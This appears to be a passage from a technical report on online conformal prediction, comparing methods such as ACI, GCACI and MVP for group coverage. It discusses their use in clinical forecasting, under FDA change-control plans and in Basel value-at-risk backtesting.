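It is harder than in ACI to prove that the tallies stay small, because one group's number can keep rising while another's falls, as long as their sum stays moderate. Ramalingam and colleagues therefore track the sum of the squared numbers. For scores between 0 and 1, k groups and α below 0.5, a miss adds at most 2η(1−α) + η²(1−α)²k to this sum, and a success adds at most η²α²k. After T patients, the excess in every group is therefore at most

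√(T × [(1−α)²k + 2(1−α)/η]).

With 10,000 patients, ten groups, a 90% target and a step of 0.05, this bound allows 664 excess misses. It is useless for a group of 1,000 patients, whose target is 100 misses. Ramalingam and colleagues prove that growth like √T is unavoidable if membership can be partial, for example when membership is the probability that a patient has a condition. They conjecture that a much better bound holds when membership is yes or no.

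Even ACI's tighter bound gives small groups the least protection. An excess of 21 misses adds about 0.1 percentage points to the miss rate in a group of 20,000 patients, but more than 10 points in a group of 200.

### Balancing a record for every group

Bastani and colleagues designed MVP to give coverage for each threshold value within each group, which is a stricter standard than GCACI's. It works as follows:

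1. MVP divides the possible thresholds into bands, such as 40–50 mg/dL, and keeps a coverage record for every combination of group and band.
2. When a patient arrives, it gives each band a total imbalance across that patient's groups. Too much coverage counts as positive and too little as negative, and large imbalances get extra weight.
3. If every band has covered too often, it sets the threshold to zero. If every band has covered too rarely, it uses the widest range.
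4. Otherwise, it finds two neighbouring bands with opposite signs and picks a threshold at their border, using chance to decide which band the threshold falls in.

Suppose the imbalance is −2 for the 40–50 band and +6 for the 50–60 band. MVP uses a threshold just below 50 with probability 6/8 and exactly 50 with probability 2/8. The two thresholds give almost identical ranges, so nearly every result falls inside both or outside both. The patient's result pushes the chosen band's record up or down, but the average imbalance of the chosen band is 0.75 × (−2) + 0.25 × 6 = 0. The result therefore makes the imbalances neither better nor worse on average, which keeps them from building up.

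For a group and band with n patients, MVP's bound shrinks as 1/√n, about the rate that chance alone would produce, but its constant is very large. With two groups and ten bands, the bound is still above 100 percentage points when n is 10,000. Bastani and colleagues suspect that the large constant comes from their proof rather than the algorithm.

MVP did much better in tests than this bound suggests. In simulated data with 20 overlapping groups, its coverage was close to the target in every group, and its ranges were narrower than those of the widest-range method. On US Census data with groups defined by race and sex, it again came closest to the target.

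A regret guarantee can also produce group coverage. Ramalingam and colleagues prove that low swap regret is equivalent to coverage for each threshold value, and that this equivalence also holds within each group.

### Which method converges faster?

Ramalingam and colleagues compared GCACI with MVP on three datasets, with a 90% target on each. One contained 5,283 days of share volatility, with 20 overlapping groups of trading days, and another contained measurements of aircraft wing noise. The third was the closest to a medical setting. It contained Census data on the incomes of 52,794 people, first from California and then from Pennsylvania, with 12 groups based mostly on race and sex.

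GCACI reached the target much faster on all three, and MVP never fully converged for some of the smaller groups. GCACI's group numbers also stayed small throughout, so its coverage errors shrank in proportion to group size, much faster than the proof guarantees.

However, the comparison measured coverage but not width, and GCACI ran with a step of 1, the largest possible score. At that step, a miss raises the threshold for a patient in two groups by 1.8 times the largest possible error. The next similar patient would usually get a range that includes every possible result. Oversized ranges improve GCACI's measured coverage, as they do ACI's, so the test doesn't show that GCACI's ranges would be more useful to a doctor than MVP's. A hospital would want to compare the widths of MVP's ranges with those of GCACI at a moderate step.

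### Conformal prediction in clinical studies

Health data tend to change, which is a reason to update thresholds in medicine. *Uncertainty in lung cancer stage for survival estimation via set‐valued classification* (2022) notes that treatment practices and patient populations typically shift gradually, although this may not matter over a short period. The three clinical studies below nevertheless calibrate in advance rather than updating after each outcome. All three analysed existing patient data, so they are evidence for conformal prediction in medicine but not for its online form.

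*Uncertainty-Calibrated Prediction of Randomly-Timed Biomarker Trajectories with Conformal Bands* (2025) forecasts how measurements such as the volume of the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, change over time. It aimed for 90% coverage. Three of the five forecasting methods fell short with their own uncertainty estimates but reached the target after conformal calibration. The other two started above 90%, and calibration narrowed their bands and brought their coverage closer to the target. The bands widened as the forecasts reached further ahead. These coverage figures are averages over patients, so they could hide poor coverage for a particular group.

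*Accelerometry-Derived Digital Biomarkers for Cardiometabolic Risk* (2026) predicts the risk of heart and metabolic disease from motion-sensor data in NHANES, a US health survey that oversamples minorities. It applies split conformal prediction with a 90% coverage target, then measures coverage by sex and for five categories of race and ethnicity. This can reveal a gap in coverage between groups, but using the same threshold for everyone can't close it.

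COMPOSER predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and uses conformal prediction to decide when to withhold a prediction. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (2021) describes how the system compares each new patient with stored examples of patients with and without sepsis, and makes no prediction if the patient resembles neither set closely enough. Its designers chose the examples to favour catching sepsis over avoiding false alarms, because a missed case does far more harm. An online threshold would eventually adapt to unfamiliar patients, but only after making mistakes on some of them.

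### Results that arrive late

The glucose forecasts can be checked the next morning. Many medical outcomes take months, and a method can't correct for a miss until the outcome is known.

ACI's guarantee still holds, in a weaker form, when each result arrives after a fixed number d of further forecasts. A new miss can happen only while the threshold in use is below the largest possible score, but up to d earlier misses may not have raised that threshold yet. The number of misses above the target can therefore be larger by up to (1−α)d.

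A clinic that forecasts a test result 60 days ahead for ten patients a day has 600 forecasts outstanding at any time. With a 90% target and a step of 0.05, this delay raises the limit on excess misses from 21 to 561. If a change in treatment made all 600 forecast ranges miss, the clinic would see no sign of it until the first results came in.

The correction would then be far too strong. It takes nine successes to offset each miss, so offsetting 600 misses would take 5,400 successes, or a year and a half of patients. With a step of 0.05, almost all of those patients would get unlimited ranges. A step of 0.001 would avoid this, because 600 misses would raise the threshold by only about half the largest possible error, but the clinic would adapt more slowly to lasting changes.

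Some results never arrive, because patients move away, change doctors or die. ACI can track coverage only for patients whose results arrive. If sicker patients are less likely to return for the test, 90% coverage among those who return is weak evidence of coverage among the rest.

### When treatment changes the outcome

Doctors use forecasts to decide on treatment, and the treatment then changes the outcome that was forecast. If the predicted range for a patient's overnight glucose is low, a nurse may give the patient sugar. The morning reading is then normal and may lie above the range. If it does, ACI records a miss, even if the reading would have fallen within the range without the sugar.

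The coverage guarantee still holds, because ACI's proof allows outcomes to depend on the ranges in any way. But it covers outcomes under the treatment patients actually received. A doctor deciding whether to treat needs to know what would happen with and without treatment, and the observed miss rate doesn't measure that.

Alerts for deteriorating patients can mislead a system that learns from its record, because the response to an alert changes the outcome that gets recorded. Suppose 40 of every 100 patients with a certain pattern of symptoms would deteriorate without help, and a prompt response to an alert prevents 30 of those cases. The record then shows only 10 deteriorations per 100 alerts. A system trained on this record could classify the pattern as low-risk and stop the alerts, after which 40 in 100 would deteriorate again. Pinball regret wouldn't reveal the problem either, since it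 also uses only the outcomes that occurred.

Treating each drug as a group doesn't solve this. A hospital can ensure 90% coverage among patients who received insulin, but doctors didn't choose those patients at random, so the same ranges may not achieve that coverage for others. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* is closer to what a doctor needs because it gives a separate set for each action.

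### How regulators treat a moving threshold

In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise future changes to a medical device along with the device itself. Under the current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the manufacturer should describe the planned changes, explain how it will develop and test them, and assess their effects. Once the FDA authorises the changes, the manufacturer can make them without a new application for each one.

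The 2024 edition of FDA's guidance explicitly includes changes that software makes automatically, which it calls "continuous learning". StarFish Medical, a medical device design company, reports that the 2025 edition covers them too. Neither edition promises approval. The 2024 edition says that FDA will consider automatic changes case by case and recommends that manufacturers discuss them with the agency early.

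A plan is meant for changes that would otherwise need a new application, such as those that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Changing the threshold that determines when an intensive-care alarm sounds could have such an effect. A plan therefore seems the more likely route for ACI, because its updates change what the device does for patients. A manufacturer might still argue that ACI's update rule is a fixed part of the authorised device and that only a number inside it changes.

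Under the 2024 recommendations, the plan would state how often the threshold updates and whether it is the same everywhere or differs between hospitals or patients. It would also set acceptance criteria in advance and explain how the manufacturer will detect performance changes in patient subgroups. In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, a manufacturer may retrain an intensive-care alarm to reduce false alarms only if its sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original. A coverage guarantee alone wouldn't ensure this, because the overall miss rate can stay on target while the alarm catches fewer emergencies.

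FDA also suggests that manufacturers set "boundaries or guardrails" on automatic updates. Setting a minimum for ACI's threshold preserves the upper limit on misses, since it can only add coverage. But a maximum below the largest possible score removes the guarantee, because ACI can then keep missing without being able to widen its ranges. A manufacturer that wants a maximum could have the device withhold its forecast and alert staff when the threshold reaches that maximum, but would have to report those cases separately.

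The 2024 edition also covers whether the manufacturer has a plan to return a device to an earlier version. For ACI, restoring an old threshold erases the count of misses since that threshold was in use. With a step of 0.05, each reset allows up to 21 further excess misses, so frequent resets could keep a device's miss rate well above its target indefinitely.

These details don't yet matter for most manufacturers. Healthcare Dive's report on the 2024 guidance described the AI devices then on the market as "locked", meaning their algorithms couldn't change in use. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports that most manufacturers of AI devices had no change control plan, based on a study of devices from 2023 to 2025. FDA's broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their working life has been a draft since January 2025, and the agency has made finishing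 it a priority for the 2027 fiscal year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

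## What do the guarantees mean for financial risk?

Banks have been subject to a coverage test since the Basle Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of “backtesting”* (1996). The committee, now spelled "Basel", is a group of banking supervisors that sets international standards. Its test counts how often a bank's trading losses exceed the limit forecast by the bank's own model.

That limit is the value-at-risk (VaR). A one-day 99% VaR of $10 million means that the bank expects to lose more than $10 million on only 1% of days. A day with a larger loss is called an exception. In the terms used so far, the day's loss is the score, the VaR is the threshold, an exception is a miss, and α is 0.01. A profit never counts as a miss, however large it is.

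### The traffic-light test

The current rules are in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*. The version in the committee's rulebook in August 2026 has an effective date of 1 January 2023, but it binds banks only where national authorities adopt it. The test covers the last 250 trading days, about a year. Each day, the bank compares its VaR with its actual result and with the result that the previous evening's positions would have produced without any trading. It counts exceptions separately for each result, and the larger count determines the zone. A day with missing data also counts as an exception.

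| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Capital multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 1.50 |
| 5 | Amber | 1.70 |
| 6 | Amber | 1.76 |
| 7 | Amber | 1.83 |
| 8 | Amber | 1.88 |
| 9 | Amber | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 |

The multiplier scales the capital the bank must hold against trading losses. If the model's figure is $100 million, a fifth exception raises the requirement from $150 million to $170 million. In the red zone, the supervisor may also forbid the bank from using the model.

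Five exceptions in 250 days suggest 98% coverage instead of 99%. If losses follow a normal distribution, the 99% quantile is about 1.13 times the 98% quantile, so the first increase raises the multiplier from 1.5 to 1.5 × 1.13, or about 1.70.

A correct model has 2.5 exceptions a year on average, but according to the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, chance pushes it out of the green zone in 10.8% of years if the days are independent. The probability of this happening at least once in ten separate years is therefore 68%. Inaccurate models also often stay green. A model with 98% coverage, which has twice as many exceptions as it should, does so in 43.9% of years, and one with 97% coverage does so in 12.8%. No single cut-off keeps both error rates low, so the committee added an amber zone.

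The limits for individual trading desks are looser. A desk can no longer use its model if it has more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level or more than 30 at the 97.5% level. By the committee's probabilities, a desk whose "99%" VaR covers only 95% of days has a 51.8% chance of staying within the 12-exception limit.

### Passing with poor forecasts

The trick of alternating between unlimited and empty ranges also defeats this test. A bank that stated a VaR of $1 billion on 99 days out of 100 and zero on the remaining day would always be in the green zone, as long as it never lost $1 billion.

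ACI can also guarantee a green result, but the step size this takes makes the forecasts useless. Suppose the bank can't lose more than $100 million in a day. With a step of $5 million, ACI's bound allows 23 exceptions in 250 days, far into the red zone. A step of $70 million lowers the limit to four, which is in the green zone. But each exception then raises the VaR forecast by $69.3 million, and each day without one lowers it by only $0.7 million.

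Ranking forecasters by coverage can also put honest ones in the wrong order. *Elicitability and backtesting* (Nolde and Ziegel, 2016) simulated a market whose volatility changed from day to day. One forecaster, the "magician", knew the exact distribution of each day's loss. Another, the "historian", used the 99% quantile of the last 1,000 losses, whatever the current volatility. Over 5,000 days, losses exceeded the magician's forecast on 1.08% of days and the historian's on 0.96%, so the historian was closer to the 1% target. The difference was only six days, well within chance. The historian's average pinball loss was about 10% higher, which correctly ranked the magician first.

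Nolde and Ziegel argue that this kind of test gives banks the wrong incentive, because a bank gains by finding the lowest capital requirement that still passes and is not rewarded for model accuracy itself.

### Clustered exceptions

Four exceptions scattered over a year are less dangerous than four in a row, because a bank can rebuild its reserves between isolated losses. The traffic-light test gives the same result in both cases.

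In 1998, the economist Peter Christoffersen proposed the stricter condition that the probability of an exception should be 1% every day, given everything known the evening before. This is the same as correct coverage at each moment, and it implies that exceptions are independent.

His test for independence compares two models of the record. In the first, the probability of an exception is the same every day. In the second, it may depend on whether the previous day had an exception. The test statistic is twice the difference between the models' log-likelihoods, each calculated with its best-fitting probabilities. If exceptions are independent, the statistic exceeds 3.84 in about 5% of long records.

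Consider two years of 250 days with four exceptions each:

| | Scattered year | Clustered year |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions after a day without one | 4 of 245 | 1 of 245 |
| Exceptions after an exception | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Test statistic | 0.13 | 23.5 |

In the clustered year, the log-likelihood is −20.49 for the model with one probability and −8.75 for the model with two. Twice the difference is 23.5, so the test rejects independence. Both years are in the green zone under the Basel rules.

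The test compares each day only with the day before, so if the four exceptions fell on alternate days within the same eight-day period, the statistic would again be 0.13. The dynamic quantile test, by Robert Engle and Simone Manganelli, checks whether exceptions on several earlier days, or the VaR itself, help predict the next exception.

Such tests can be unreliable at the 99% level, where exceptions are rare and pairs of exceptions are even rarer. When Nolde and Ziegel included earlier exceptions in a related test, it rejected every model in their 5,000-day simulation, including the one that used the true distribution. A rejection is therefore weaker evidence against a bank than it would be if the test's error rate were really the nominal 5%.

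### Comparing models by their losses

A comparative backtest ranks a bank's model against another model. *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk* (2015) proposed this form of test, and Nolde and Ziegel developed it as follows:

1. The regulator chooses a standard model.
2. Each day, both models forecast the VaR, and each forecast incurs a pinball loss.
3. The regulator averages the daily difference between the two losses.
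4. A Diebold–Mariano test, which allows for dependence between days, determines whether the average is too far from zero to be chance.

In a comparative backtest, the bank's model is green if it is significantly better than the standard model, red if it is significantly worse and yellow if the difference is not significant. This reverses the burden of proof in an exception count, which a bank passes unless the data show that its model is wrong. To pass a comparative backtest, the bank has to show that its model is better.

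Suppose a bank's daily results follow a normal distribution centred on zero. The correct 99% VaR is $5 million on 200 calm days and $20 million on 50 turbulent ones. One model forecasts these values, while a second uses a constant VaR of $14.1 million, chosen to give the right number of exceptions.

| | Responsive model | Constant model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected exceptions, calm days | 2 | 0 |
| Expected exceptions, turbulent days | 0.5 | 2.5 |
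| Average VaR | $8 million | $14.1 million |
| Expected pinball loss over the year | $23 million | $44 million |

Both models are expected to produce 2.5 exceptions, so counting exceptions can't distinguish them. Pinball loss shows a clear difference, because the constant model's forecast is too high on calm days and too low on turbulent ones.

The total difference in pinball loss is a form of regret measured against the standard model instead of the best fixed threshold in hindsight. The standard model is harder to beat in a changing market because it can respond to volatility. In the example, the constant model is close to the best fixed threshold, so its regret against that threshold would be near zero. Unlike a regret guarantee, a comparative backtest only evaluates past performance.

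Nolde and Ziegel recommend using both tests. A bank would first have to pass a test based on its exceptions, and then its model would be compared with the standard model. The first test is needed because a bank can beat a weak standard model and still have too many exceptions. The second test rewards accuracy among the models that pass.

On 10,920 days of NASDAQ index returns, the two stages largely agreed. Only two of six models passed a two-sided test of the exception rate, and they also had the lowest pinball loss. Both used extreme value theory, a branch of statistics for estimating rare events from the largest observations. The worst model assumed normal errors and had exceptions on 2.3% of days.

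However, a year of data is probably too little for the second stage. In the simulations, rankings became reasonably stable only with at least 1,000 days of data, and Nolde and Ziegel warn that an unrepresentative sample of 250 days can badly distort both kinds of test.

In a published reply, *Discussion of "Elicitability and backtesting"*, Holzmann and Klar (2017) compared models in pairs and scored their forecasts of the whole upper tail of losses instead of the VaR alone. This distinguished better between models at levels up to 95%, but the regulatory level of 99% remains difficult. Kratz (2017), in a reply with the same title, asked whether the difference between two models' scores is stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour stays the same over time. If one model is better in calm markets and the other in crises, the average difference depends on how many crises the sample contains.

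### Online conformal methods for VaR

In the original ACI paper, Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of 12 stocks, predicting the size of each day's price movement, up or down, with a 90% target. Zhang and colleagues tested on AMD and Liu and colleagues on American Express, both putting ranges around a price, with targets of 90% and 95%. VaR is a harder problem because a 99% target leaves only two or three misses a year to learn from.

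Research on VaR itself is recent. *Proxy-Reliance Control in Conformal Recalibration of One-Sided Value-at-Risk* (2026) lists applications to large panels of crypto-assets and to portfolio selection. The most informative comparison is in *Taming Tail Risk in Financial Markets* (2026), where Schmitt tested several online methods on 1,751 days of a US stock index, from January 2018 to the end of 2024, a period that includes the COVID-19 crash.

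Each method added a buffer to the value at risk (VaR) forecast by an existing model. Historical simulation takes a quantile of the last 500 days' losses, so it reacts slowly. GARCH estimates current volatility from recent price movements and reacts quickly.

Schmitt compared ACI with two methods of his own that take a weighted quantile of past forecast errors. Time weighting makes older errors count less. With a decay rate of 0.01 per day, for example, an error from 100 days ago has 37% of the weight of a current one. Regime weighting also reduces the weight of errors from days whose volatility differed from today's. The table shows results for a 99% target, with the average VaR as a percentage of the portfolio's value. The last two columns give the results of two tests, one on the number of exceptions and the other the dynamic quantile test.

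| Forecast and adjustment | Exceptions | Average VaR | Count | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation | 1.83% | 3.41% | Fail | Fail |
| With ACI | 1.48% | 4.57% | Pass | Fail |
| With time weighting | 0.86% | 4.93% | Pass | Fail |
| GARCH | 1.94% | 2.60% | Fail | Fail |
| With ACI | 1.14% | 3.30% | Pass | Pass |
| With time weighting | 0.86% | 3.25% | Pass | Pass |

ACI corrected the number of exceptions for both models but their clustering only for GARCH. With historical simulation, 16 of ACI's 26 exceptions fell in the most volatile two fifths of days. ACI widens its buffer only after an exception, so each move from a calm market to a turbulent one produces several exceptions before the VaR is high enough. With GARCH, the forecast rises with volatility. Only one of ACI's 20 exceptions fell in the most volatile fifth of days, and ten fell in the calmest fifth.

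The forecasting model also had a large effect on VaR. Schmitt repeated the test on 16 US stock portfolios without retuning the methods. With ACI, switching from historical simulation to GARCH cut the average VaR from 5.21% to 3.99% and brought exception rates closer to the target. Thirteen portfolios passed the clustering test, up from none.

Regime weighting is most useful when a bank must keep a slow model. With historical simulation, it reduced the exception rate on the most volatile fifth of days to 0.82%, compared with 1.64% for ACI, averaged over the 16 portfolios. However, the average VaR was 20% higher, which would be a daily cost to the bank.

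DtACI, whose guarantee concerns regret over short periods, had too many exceptions on the index with all three forecasting models in the study. Its exception rates ranged from 1.54% to 1.88%, and it failed the count test each time. Schmitt attributes this partly to its calibration window of 252 days, in which the worst 1% is only two or three losses. At a 97.5% target, DtACI with GARCH had 2.97% exceptions and passed.

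These results give little reason to choose ACI over time weighting when the forecasting model is good. Time weighting had fewer exceptions with GARCH and a slightly lower average VaR. ACI's advantage is that its guarantee holds on arbitrary data. For the weighted methods, Schmitt proves only that coverage falls short by at most twice the weighted average difference between past and current error distributions, and the proof assumes that errors are independent once volatility is known. At 99% coverage, if the distributions differ by one percentage point on average, the bound allows exceptions on up to 3% of days instead of 1%.

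The study doesn't report pinball loss, so we can't tell which method would do better in a comparative backtest. Average VaR is also only a rough measure of capital cost, because the regulatory requirement isn't simply a multiple of VaR.

Regulation may also be an obstacle. For trading desks, the Basel rules specify a VaR based on the most recent 12 months of data, with every day weighted equally. Time weighting doesn't appear to comply, and a VaR that ACI adjusts after each exception may not either. A bank could still use such methods for its internal limits.

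### The size of a loss

Neither an exception count nor the VaR depends on how bad the worst days are. Suppose two portfolios have the same losses on 99% of days, the largest being $10 million. On the worst 1% of days, portfolio A loses $11 million and portfolio B loses $100 million. Both have a 99% VaR of $10 million and the same expected number of exceptions.

Each of B's exceptions incurs 90 times the pinball loss of one of A's, yet a method that minimises pinball loss would not need to raise B's VaR. Each extra dollar of VaR reduces the loss by 99 cents on 1% of days and adds one cent on the other 99%, so the average loss stays the same. Low pinball regret therefore doesn't ensure that a bank holds enough capital to survive B's worst days.

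For this reason, regulators now base capital on expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days. The Basel standard uses the worst 2.5% of days. If both portfolios lose $10 million on the next-worst 1.5% of days, the expected shortfall is $10.4 million for A and $46 million for B. The traffic-light test still counts VaR exceptions, so it doesn't check expected shortfall directly.

Comparing expected shortfall forecasts is harder than comparing VaR forecasts, because no scoring rule for expected shortfall alone always gives the true value the best average score. A rule that scores it together with the VaR at the same level can do this. Under the rule that Nolde and Ziegel favour, a bank that states the correct VaR and an expected shortfall of r has an average score of

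0.025 × (e/r − 1 + ln r),

where e is the true expected shortfall and lower scores are better. This is lowest when r equals e. For portfolio B, stating $46 million gives 0.096, while claiming A's $10.4 million gives 0.144. A comparative backtest with this rule would therefore penalise a bank for understating its worst losses even if its exception count were perfect. If a bank fails, though, the combined score doesn't show whether the VaR forecast, the expected shortfall forecast or both were at fault.
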